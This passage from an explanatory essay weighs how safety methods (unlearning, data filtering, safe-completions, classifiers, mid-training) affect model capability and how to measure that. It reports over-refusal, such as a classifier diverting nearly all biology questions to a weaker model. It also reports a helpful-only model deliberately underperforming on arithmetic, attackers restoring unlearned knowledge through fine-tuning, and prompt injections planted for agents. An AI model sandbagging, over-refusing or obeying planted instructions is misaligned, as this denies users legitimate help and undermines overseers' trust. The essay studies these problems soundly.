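Training minimises the first term plus a weighted version of the second. Suppose that a sentence about anthrax used to produce the activations (2, 1), $u$ is (0, 1) and $c$ is 6. Training then pulls the activations towards (0, 6), which is unrelated to anthrax, so the later layers receive little information they can use. A sentence about cathedrals that used to produce (3, 0) should still do so. An earlier version of the method chose the direction $u$ less arbitrarily, by comparing the model's activations when a prompt called it a novice in a hazardous subject with its activations when the prompt called it an expert.

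On Zephyr-7B, a public chat model, RMU lowered the score on WMDP's biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. The score on MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The model kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science, but its scores fell sharply on two more closely related subjects, introductory virology and computer security. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so even a large loss in these two barely changes the average.

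The choice of ordinary text probably explains much of this loss. The text came from Wikipedia, so little in the training protected virology in particular. The researchers had also collected harmless biology papers for this purpose, but RMU worked better when the ordinary text was very different from the hazardous text, because similar text retaught the model what it was supposed to forget. Using Wikipedia made the deletion more thorough but less precise. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) similarly criticizes methods like RMU for disturbing activations without regard to which features they carry, and proposes a more selective disturbance for places where hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap.

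Retraining can also easily reverse RMU's deletion. RMU held up well against an automated search for jailbreaks, which broke an unmodified 34-billion-parameter model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. But *The WMDP Benchmark* acknowledges that its method doesn't stop people from restoring the knowledge in a public model by retraining it. According to *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), unlearned models often acquire components that suppress the knowledge instead of losing it, and retraining undoes the suppression.

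### Filtering hazardous text before pretraining

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) draws a practical lesson from this. Because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it, the best time to act may be before pretraining. Filtering does this by taking hazardous documents out of the pretraining text. O'Brien and colleagues used it on models with 6.9 billion parameters:

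1. They had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained.
2. They searched the pretraining text for documents containing at least two of these terms, and found them in about 8% of documents.
3. A strict filter removed all of those documents. A more lenient one used a trained classifier in the last stage of pretraining to keep the documents that looked harmless.
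4. They trained each model from scratch on 550 billion tokens, the same amount as an unfiltered model.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power of the training run. But it happens before the model is trained, so there is no earlier version to compare with. Researchers have to train a second model on unfiltered text, which is expensive, and some differences between the two will be accidental. For instance, the model trained with the lenient filter scored 54% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, while the unfiltered model scored 47%, and removing virology papers is unlikely to have caused that improvement.

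Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and the team also had to remove nearly a third of them because three language models could all answer those from the options alone. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0%, the strictly filtered one 35.4% and the leniently filtered one 34.0%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the strict filter lowered the score from 36.3% to 24.4%, about the level of guessing. The MMLU score fell from 44.9% to 43.2% with the strict filter and to 44.8% with the lenient one.

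O'Brien and colleagues report no apparent net loss in subjects outside biology, but that leaves out biology itself, where the risk of loss is greatest. The filter's list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set where about a third were hazardous, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Its terms included "bioinformatics", "immunosuppressive therapies" and "memory b cells". Among ordinary web pages, where hazardous documents are much rarer, the share of flagged documents that are harmless is probably higher.

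Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the pretraining data. They then tested the model on harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, which an overly aggressive filter should affect first. At their chosen threshold, they found no significant drop on these questions, on MMLU as a whole, or in predicting code and prose. However, the score on hazardous questions fell only from 33.7% to 30.8%, and a filter that removes so little can more easily spare neighbouring subjects. The unfiltered model scored less than nine points above guessing, and the filter removed a third of that margin.

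Filtering individual tokens may be more precise than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that a model can learn from small fragments of text, as GPT-2 did when it picked up basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. They therefore removed individual medical tokens and kept the rest of each document. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical papers only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Token filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to guessing, slightly lowered the score in biology and had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

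Studies disagree on how well filtering resists an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted fine-tuning on hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi found that filtering alone failed after 0.1 million tokens. The studies used different models and subjects, but the difference in how they measured success probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi counted an attack as successful once the model could predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model, and a model can make much of that improvement by learning vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which require specific facts.

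Current practice lags behind this research. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, describes filtering out adult content and personal data but leaves detecting individual harms to future work. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien reports seeing little about filtering from developers of open-source models. Developers of biological models have gone further. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

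### Lost help for medicine and defence

People who work against the same hazards are the most likely to need the deleted knowledge. A vaccine researcher needs virology and a network defender needs computer security, the two subjects that RMU damaged most. The WMDP team decided against unlearning chemistry because it was unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the loss of general ability, which is also the worry behind the aspirin example.

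The usual reply is to keep two versions of the model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, a summary of the test it helped create, the Center for AI Safety suggests that approved security professionals and virology researchers could use the unrestricted version. O'Brien and colleagues suggest instead that the provider give a filtered model access to a database of dual-use knowledge when it is working for a trusted user. Either way, someone has to check who the users are and what they intend.

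This answers the objection for private models but not for public ones, where the case for deletion is strongest. A developer can't publish the full version for approved users only. A hospital that runs a public model on its own computers, perhaps to keep patient records private, would get the version without the knowledge.

### Knowledge supplied after training

A model can also use facts that it never learned, if a user pastes them into the prompt or a search tool finds them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they could still understand and use facts that filtering had removed.

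Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models mostly stopped them from answering, even when they were given the abstract. Like RMU, circuit breaking changes the activations that hazardous text produces, but it does so by making them perpendicular to their old values. Every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models on hazardous text and supplied the abstract.

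O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who has the search tool could simply read the document, so the model adds little. This is convincing when a document states the answer outright, as these abstracts did, but less so when the task is to find twenty documents, notice that two disagree and explain the result to a beginner. A filtered model that is good at general science could still help with that.

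### The cost of relearning

Every method of removing knowledge so far can be reversed, so defenders of removal argue that reversing it is hard. An attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can easily run thousands, but still needs data to train on. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and they expect that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how much effort a useful dataset would take. The need for data would stop an amateur more reliably than a government, and it would be a weaker barrier if other AI systems could write the training material.

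Filtering has a clear advantage over circuit breaking when nobody is attacking the model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. A company that adapts a filtered public model for its own use would therefore not add that knowledge by accident.

### Whether a model must know a hazard to refuse it

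If a model has never read about nerve agents, it might not recognise a question about them as one to refuse. Earlier research gives some reason for concern, because models trained on less toxic text became worse at identifying toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this problem applies to tendencies, such as being abusive, which a model can show without precise knowledge. Technical facts, by contrast, come from a small share of documents, and a model can't state them without having learned them.

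Rathi and Radford tested the objection by training their filtered models to refuse consumer health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. They think the token-removal model only had to distinguish familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than judging whether something is harmful.

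But in their experiment, the models had to refuse an entire subject. A developer usually wants a model to refuse some chemistry questions and answer others. When Rathi and Radford tested whether filtered models could distinguish neurology from infectious disease, the models struggled. Filtering may therefore make broad refusals easier and fine distinctions harder, which would lead models to refuse more harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones.

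*Mark, Don't Erase* instead keeps the hazardous knowledge, so that the model can draw that boundary more finely. The model gives a hazardous answer only after a special marker at the start of its own reply. The provider's software can place the marker there but a user's message can't, and the model refuses users who paste it into their prompts. *Mark, Don't Erase* acknowledges the risk if someone bypasses this arrangement. If the weights are public, anyone who runs the model controls that software and can add the marker themselves. The method therefore suits private models, and can't replace deletion for public ones, where the argument for deletion is strongest.

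### Unchanged outside a named set

Bhardwaj and Poria already allowed a developer to delete selected facts. On this view, deletion becomes an obligation for the gravest hazards, and the developer has to say in advance what they are. The knowledge requirement changes from "unchanged" to "unchanged outside a named set". Let $H$ be the named hazards, $N$ the harmless subjects closest to them and $R$ everything else. For multiple-choice tests, the requirement could then take this form, with a margin $m$ for each set:

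$$\text{score}_{\text{after}}(H) \le \text{chance} + m_H \qquad \Delta_{\text{tax}}(N) \le m_N \qquad \Delta_{\text{tax}}(R) \le m_R$$

For a public model, the first condition would also have to hold after a specified amount of hostile fine-tuning. Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones need their own limit, and $N$ needs one for the same reason.

The result depends on where the developer draws the line between $H$ and $N$. *The WMDP Benchmark* counts the loss of introductory virology as a failure of precision. O'Brien and colleagues leave virology out of their test of harmless biology because it overlaps so much with the hazardous questions. A drop in a model's virology score is therefore damage under the first definition and close to success under the second.

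## The view that refusal training is the wrong tool

Refusing is only one way for a model to avoid giving harmful help. It could instead answer the harmless part of a question, or carry out a task with tools that can't do much damage. A developer could also teach safety earlier in training, or have a separate program screen requests. People who favour these alternatives think adding refusals is the wrong goal, and each alternative changes what it would mean to leave the rest of the model unchanged.

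### Rewarding the most helpful safe answer

OpenAI introduced a method called safe-completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. The announcement, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user could be preparing for a holiday, doing a school project or building explosives. A model trained to refuse either answers in full or declines, depending on how it classifies the user's intent.

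Safe-completion training evaluates the reply instead of the user's purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), the model first learns through SFT to reason about written safety policies. RL then penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including indirect help such as steering the user towards a safe alternative.

One simple reward with these properties multiplies a safety score $s$ by a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1:

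$$r = s \times h$$

The table applies it to three possible replies to the firework question, with invented scores.

| Reply | $s$ | $h$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact energies and a design for a firing circuit | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| How igniters work in general, and where licensed operators find exact figures | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

The general explanation scores highest, whoever is asking. A grader that checked only for refusal could not score it properly.

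Bhardwaj and Poria's condition on harmful requests still applies, because it ruled out only harmful help. But a model's refusal rate no longer shows whether it meets that condition. Over-refusal is also no longer a separate side effect, because training gives needless refusals a low reward.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares safe-completion training with refusal training, both in controlled experiments and in OpenAI's products, using GPT-5 and the earlier o3. Models trained with safe-completion were safer on dual-use prompts and much more helpful, and their remaining failures were less severe. Human and automated graders consistently preferred them. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in far more than its safety training.

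OpenAI's current Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, also leaves much to the model's judgment. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised it around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most other rules are defaults that users and developers can change. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

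The main objection to safe-completions is that partial answers are hard to grade. Almost anyone can recognise a refusal, but grading a partial answer requires knowing how much each detail would help someone do harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++* when they tested Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks. For each dangerous question, a language model wrote a list of criteria. A reply counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as a reply from a model without safeguards. If the unprotected model met 16, a reply that met seven would count as safe, even if those seven included the one step an amateur couldn't work out. A user could also ask twice and combine two replies graded as safe into a dangerous one. Training that rewards helpfulness up to such a threshold could teach a model to stop just short of it.

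Written policies may not help much with these cases. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a compromise that avoids some of the grading problem. The compromise keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, but has the model explain its refusals and offer constructive alternatives.

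### When the harm is in an action

Grading the reply works when the harm is in the text. But many models now also act as agents that send messages, move money and delete records for a user. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal training is a category error for agents. A command to delete user 7731 is harmless as text, but running it can do harm, depending on what the user authorised and who gave the instruction. The source matters because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or document the agent reads.

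They propose judging an action $a$ by three properties, and call it aligned only if it has all of them:

- **Competence:** the action accomplishes what the user wanted.
- **Restraint:** the authority it uses falls within the authority $A$ that the user granted, or $\text{auth}(a) \subseteq A$.
- **Resistance:** it doesn't carry out a malicious request or a planted instruction.

The usual score awards points only for complying with benign requests and refusing malicious ones. Li and Zhao point out that it can't distinguish an agent that uses a tool limited to one folder from one that uses a tool covering the whole account.

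For example, suppose a user asks an agent to delete duplicate files in a folder called Invoices, and grants access to that folder only. The agent could respond in three ways:

| Response | Usual score | Competence | Restraint | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the duplicates with the folder tool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Deletes the same files with the account-wide tool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

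Both ways of deleting the files get full marks under the usual scoring, even though a mistake with the account-wide tool could delete the user's tax records. Agents may well choose that tool, because broad tools often let them leave out details such as a folder name. In one study that Li and Zhao cite, leading models used only the access they needed throughout the task on fewer than 15% of requests, even though nobody was attacking them.

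Li and Zhao also argue that the alignment tax is an artefact of the usual score, which uses refusal to measure both competence and resistance to planted instructions. A model can therefore appear more resistant by refusing more often, but it then completes fewer tasks. If evaluators measured competence and resistance separately, an agent could do well on both by finishing the task and ignoring any planted instruction.

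This is a good argument about a tax that consists of extra refusals, but it doesn't explain why Qwen's scores fell on tests like IFEval, which don't score whether a model refuses or complies. Some of the evidence that Li and Zhao cite also points to a real loss of ability. Models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless agent tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. A trained model also deleted an account in 78% of attacks that disguised the deletion request as a product test, while the base model refused. This training targeted planted instructions rather than harmful requests from users, so ordinary safety fine-tuning may not do as much damage.

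Their remedy is to enforce safety outside the model. A separate program would compare each proposed action with the user's permissions, then allow it, narrow it or ask a person. The model would need no defensive training that could reduce its abilities. The requirement would then be that the agent complete the task without exceeding the user's permissions.

Someone still has to specify those permissions, which is easy for duplicate invoices but hard for "sort out my finances while I'm away". Li and Zhao list specifying permissions as an open problem, along with how many legitimate actions the program would block and how permissions should pass to other agents. Blocking a tool the task needs would reduce utility just as a refusal does.

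They also understate what the model can know. They say the text it reads doesn't show what authority it has been granted, but a user may name the folder, and a developer can list permissions in the system prompt. Their proposal also doesn't resolve the methamphetamine question, because they accept refusal as a suitable tool when the harm is in the text.

### Teaching safety together with other skills

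If safety depends on general understanding, a developer could teach the two together. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. In the paper's example, a model helping with account recovery has to know how authentication works and make sure that the owner stays in control. The same knowledge helps it recognise an attempt to break into someone else's account.

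They start with prompts that already have reference answers, a quarter of them unsafe, and prepare the training data as follows:

1. The base model writes a document about each prompt, setting out the goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond.
2. It then writes out its reasoning and an answer based on that document.
3. A larger model checks the results and rejects poor ones.

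A mathematics problem and a jailbreak get the same kind of document. The base model then trains on about 200 million tokens of these documents. The table shows the results for three Qwen3 base models before any fine-tuning. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests, including jailbreaks, for which the model gives harmful help, and utility is the average score over seven tests.

| Model size | Attack success before | Attack success after | Utility before | Utility after |
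|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 30.4 | 8.4 | 29.8 | 58.6 |
| 4 billion | 34.1 | 6.6 | 47.6 | 73.1 |
| 8 billion | 25.4 | 4.9 | 70.3 | 77.1 |

These utility gains overstate the method's benefit, because three quarters of the new material shows a base model how to answer ordinary questions. A fairer comparison adds SFT with equal amounts of safety and general data to both versions. After this SFT, the strongest version of the 8-billion-parameter model without mid-training had an attack success rate of 10.5% and a utility score of 78.3, compared with 3.4% and 78.1 with mid-training. Mid-training therefore made this model much safer but left its utility almost unchanged.

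The stage of training seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues used the same reasoning examples for SFT on the 4-billion-parameter model, attack success was 22.8% and utility was 68.9. Using the examples for mid-training instead gave an attack success of 7.5% and a utility of 74.7. The gain in safety also lasted through later RL. Training on general prompts alone, without safety prompts and rewards, lowered the base model's final safety score by 13.2 points but the mid-trained model's by only 1.4.

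Teaching safety during mid-training doesn't by itself prevent over-refusal. When all the mid-training prompts were unsafe, attack success fell to zero, but over-refusal rose sharply and utility dropped. The balance of the data still matters, as it does in fine-tuning. The largest model had only 8 billion parameters. A developer who wants to change the policy later may also have to repeat mid-training and everything after it.

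Testing the requirement also needs a different comparison, because the same training teaches both safety and general skills. Comparing the model before and after training would combine the two effects. To isolate the effect of the safety training, a researcher would have to compare the trained model with one that had the same general training without the unsafe prompts.

### Teaching a model how AI systems should behave

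Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, start even earlier. They suggest that models learn how to behave partly from what people write about AI, much of which describes systems that deceive or seek power. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text that included synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations.

They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with the extra documents. On scenarios that the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out most discussion of AI worked less well, lowering the two rates to 31% and 22%. The benefit of the extra documents persisted after SFT and DPO, with rates of 34% for the baseline and 9% for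 the model with the extra documents when a prompt asked them to be helpful, harmless and honest.

General ability fell slightly, from an average of 49% on seven tests for the baseline to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training and 47% when they appeared only near the end. Adding them throughout lowered the score on an easy science test from 85% to 74%. Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so they can't tell how much of this was chance.

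The main limitation is that their scenarios test tendencies such as deception and power-seeking, not whether a model refuses harmful requests. A model could choose the honest option every time and still explain how to make methamphetamine. Zhao and colleagues trained on the same kind of data and tested harmful requests. The training lowered attack success when the later SFT included safety examples, but did no better than their ordinary SFT baseline when the later examples were all general. The comparison is rough because different models wrote the SFT examples.

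Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about fine-tuning itself in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They say that training even a narrow behaviour often has broad effects on a model's understanding of who it is. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. If Claude learned to follow this rule even when it didn't help the person, it might come to see itself as the kind of entity that puts protecting itself above meeting that person's needs. They therefore generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, and try to explain the rules they keep.

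If Anthropic is right, refusals can't be changed alone, because training a model to refuse also teaches it something about its own character. A before-and-after comparison on MMLU would not detect that second effect. The constitution presents the idea as Anthropic's present understanding and gives no experiment for it. The results of Tice and colleagues offer some indirect support, since training on documents about how AI systems behave also changed the models' choices in scenarios the documents didn't cover.

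The usual reply is that rules are easier to check. Askell and colleagues agree that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and make a model harder to manipulate, so they keep a few absolute prohibitions for the most serious cases. OpenAI puts more weight on rules. Mowshowitz describes the values in its updated Spec as principles and rules of action, and thinks the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened.

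### Leaving the screening to a separate classifier

A developer can also have separate classifiers screen requests and replies. This doesn't change the main model's weights, so the model keeps all its knowledge and ability. Any additional blocking of harmless requests comes from the classifiers.

Anthropic trains such classifiers on synthetic examples based on a written list of what to allow and what to block. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the first version reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

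The newer system that Cunningham and colleagues describe works in two steps. The first is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the activations the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, a small language model. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange.

Cunningham and colleagues tried this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the month ending 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of these were presumably harmful, so the false-refusal rate should be slightly lower. Their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%, so much of the improvement from 0.38% doesn't come from the new design. The new system needed 3.5% as much computing power as that older version. If the older version added about 23% to the computing power needed to run the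 model, the new one adds about 0.8%. This is close to Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, as reported in *Exstill*.

The new system was also harder to get around. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, testers found only one serious weakness, and no single jailbreak extracted detailed answers to all eight test questions. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Screening for every kind of harm would probably produce more false refusals. The classifiers protected a model that had its own safety training, so the results don't show that developers could do without that training.

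Screening works only while the developer controls access, so it can't protect models with public weights.

Users can lose utility even when the weights don't change, because the refusals may be concentrated in one subject. If biology made up 1% of queries and accounted for all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean refusing one biology question in 20. Scientists may well be among those affected, since Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

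Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 shows how large this loss can be. When a classifier flags a question, the system passes it to Opus 5, an older and less capable model. At launch this happened to almost all biology questions, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic accepted the false alarms because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon.

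In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules behind the classifier, which cut the number of biology questions going to Opus 5 by about 85%. It could do this in a few weeks without retraining Fable 5. The safeguards still block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology.

A test of Fable 5 without its classifiers would show no loss of capability from screening, even though a biologist using it at launch would have received most answers from a weaker model. The before-and-after comparison therefore has to cover the whole deployed system, including the classifiers and any fallback model.

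## How to compare a model before and after safety training

Safety fine-tuning changes a model's own weights, so a developer can't switch it off and test the same model again, as they could with a separate classifier. Researchers have to compare two versions of the model and work out which differences come from the safety data and which come from the choice of earlier version, the extra training itself, the wording of the tests, or chance.

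### The dispute over GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou's *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. One test was to determine whether numbers such as 17077 are prime. GPT-4 did much worse on it in June, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. A model can have an ability and not show it on a particular prompt. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", and the June version almost always answered "composite". On a list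 of primes, a model can score 100% by always answering "prime" or 0% by always answering "composite", without doing any arithmetic. The drop in accuracy disappeared when the test used 500 composite numbers instead.

The programming test had a similar weakness. *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be* notes that the test checked whether the models' code ran, but not whether the code was correct.

The models' behaviour had changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the prime test by 24.4 points in March but made almost no difference in June. For GPT-3.5, the same instruction did not help in March but added 15.8 points in June. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later concluded that there was no evidence the models had lost capabilities, but that users needed slightly different prompts to bring them out. Zou told Scientific American that it was very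 difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

The reply shows that the prime test could not detect a loss of capability, so one may still have occurred. For a company whose software relied on the March prompts, the change was a real loss whatever its cause.

Outside researchers had no access to the weights or the training data. A developer who runs the safety training has both, and can plan the comparison:

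1. Choose an earlier model that differs from the later one only in its safety training.
2. Train a control copy for equally long on neutral data.
3. Fix the tests, the scoring rules and the largest acceptable loss before seeing any results.
4. Give every version the same questions several times, with the same prompts, software and hardware.
5. Count refusals separately from wrong answers.
6. Compare the answers question by question, and calculate how uncertain the change is.

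### Choosing the earlier model

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant mixes the losses from safety training with the gains from instruction training. The two models also need different prompts. Harmon and colleagues had to show their base models worked examples to teach them the answer format, but the assistants didn't need the examples. They think many of the gains they saw after instruction training came from better use of knowledge the model already had.

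An instruction-tuned model needs no such help, but most public ones have already learned some refusals, whose cost the comparison would miss.

In principle, a helpful-only model avoids that problem, but developers often make one by training a finished assistant to stop refusing, so it has already been through safety training. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* examined several such models, including helpful-only versions of three Claude models and of Alibaba's Qwen. Some still refused harmful requests, and most agreed with users who described delusions. The helpful-only Claude Opus 4.5 also deliberately did worse on simple arithmetic much more often than the ordinary version when a good score would have interfered with a goal it had been given.

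These side effects can distort the comparison in either direction. If training a model to stop refusing also made it worse at following instructions, safety training would seem to harm that ability less than it does. The researchers reduced several of these problems by also teaching the model a consistent helpful-only character, though it still often agreed with delusions. Training a base model only on harmless examples doesn't guarantee a helpful-only model either. Some base models often refused harmful requests after instruction training on mathematics alone.

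The best baseline is usually the checkpoint saved just before safety training. Developers who mix refusals into ordinary SFT have no such checkpoint. They can instead train the same model twice, once with the safety examples and once with neutral examples in their place. The second version serves as both the "before" model and the control.

### A control with neutral data

Further training can change a model's scores whatever the data contain. Suppose a model scores 64 on IFEval, the test of following explicit instructions. After safety training it scores 57, while a control copy trained for equally long on neutral data scores 61. The total fall is 7 points, but 3 of them would have happened anyway. The effect of the safety data is

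$$U_{\text{control}} - U_{\text{safety}} = 61 - 57 = 4$$

Without a control, a difference in the amount of training can also hide a loss of capability. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared several ways of teaching safety during pretraining. One model, SafeLM, had the highest score for general knowledge and common sense, but it had also trained on six times as many tokens as the others, so the comparison can't show whether safety training lowered its score.

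*Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning* shows how a control works. The researchers trained models to comply with harmful requests and found that some also began to express disturbing goals. They then repeated the fine-tuning with an equal amount of harmless data instead. These models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no flagrant misbehaviour, so fine-tuning in general did not cause the changes. The experiment removed refusals, but the same design works for adding them.

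The neutral data for the control should consist of short answers, so that it matches the refusals in both number of examples and amount of text. At 40 tokens each, 10,000 refusals contain 400,000 tokens, while 10,000 ordinary answers of 400 tokens contain 4 million. The same model should write the refusals and the neutral answers, because training on another model's text can itself cause forgetting. The neutral examples also shouldn't teach anything the tests measure. For example, a control trained on following instructions would improve on IFEval and make the safety training look worse by comparison.

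One training run per version is not enough, because scores on individual questions fluctuate during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested checkpoints saved during SFT and RL. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 6.4% and 56.1% of questions had a right answer at some checkpoint and a wrong one at the end. Stopping a little earlier would have produced a different list of "forgotten" questions. Training each version several times, with the data in a different order each time, shows how much of the difference between versions is due to chance.

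### Choosing the tests

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) divides tests into three groups: what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. The paper studies models trained on legal and medical data, so its results don't measure the effect of refusals, but they show how much a short list of tests can miss. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

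A comparison of safety training needs at least four kinds of test. Each can mislead in its own way.

| What to test | Example | How a score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GSM8K, MATH | A right answer in an unexpected format counts as wrong |
| Recall without options | SimpleQA | A refusal looks like a forgotten fact |
| Following instructions | IFEval | A refusal looks like a failure to follow them |
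| Harmless requests that look harmful | XSTest | A useless answer counts as success |

Recall needs a separate test because multiple-choice questions let a model recognise or guess the answer. In SimpleQA, the model has to supply the answer itself, and questions it doesn't attempt get a separate grade. In OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, the models that reason before answering left more questions unattempted than the others, perhaps because they could tell when they didn't know the answer.

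SafeLM did well on general knowledge but scored much lower on IFEval. *Beyond Safe Data* attributes the low IFEval score to severe over-refusal of harmless requests.

The scoring rule can affect a model's measured accuracy more than safety training does. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) scored the same GSM8K answers twice, changing only the rule for extracting the final number, and accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. If safety training makes a model add a warning after its answer, a strict rule could mark many correct answers wrong, and the model would appear to have become much worse at math. Reading a sample of the newly failed answers would catch this.

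When answers must be judged for quality, researchers often use another language model as the judge, which adds another source of error. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 such judges on the same items with differently worded instructions. Rewording the instructions changed verdicts more often than repeating them unchanged did, especially when the judge rated answers from 1 to 5. The judge and its instructions should stay the same for every version of the model, and asking the judge to choose between two answers is safer than asking for a rating.

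An old test may also be too easy. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks could barely distinguish the leading models. A strong model could lose some ability and still get the same score on such a test.

### Separating refusals from wrong answers

Suppose a model gives $c$ correct answers and $w$ wrong ones, and refuses $r$ questions. Its accuracy is the product of two numbers:

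$$\frac{c}{c+w+r} = \underbrace{\frac{c+w}{c+w+r}}_{\text{share answered}} \times \underbrace{\frac{c}{c+w}}_{\text{accuracy when answered}}$$

*Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026), which is about reducing false statements, likewise reports accuracy over all questions alongside accuracy on those the model attempted.

Suppose a model answers 98% of questions before safety training and gets 70% of those right. Its overall accuracy is 0.98 × 70% = 68.6%. After training, it answers 90% of questions and still gets 70% of those right, so its overall accuracy falls to 0.90 × 70% = 63.0%. The 5.6-point drop is due entirely to refusals.

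Both parts can change at once. If accuracy on answered questions had also dropped to 66%, the overall figure would be 59.4%, a fall of 9.2 points. Multiplying the change in each part by the average of the other divides this up:

- **Refusals:** 8 points × 0.68 = 5.4 points.
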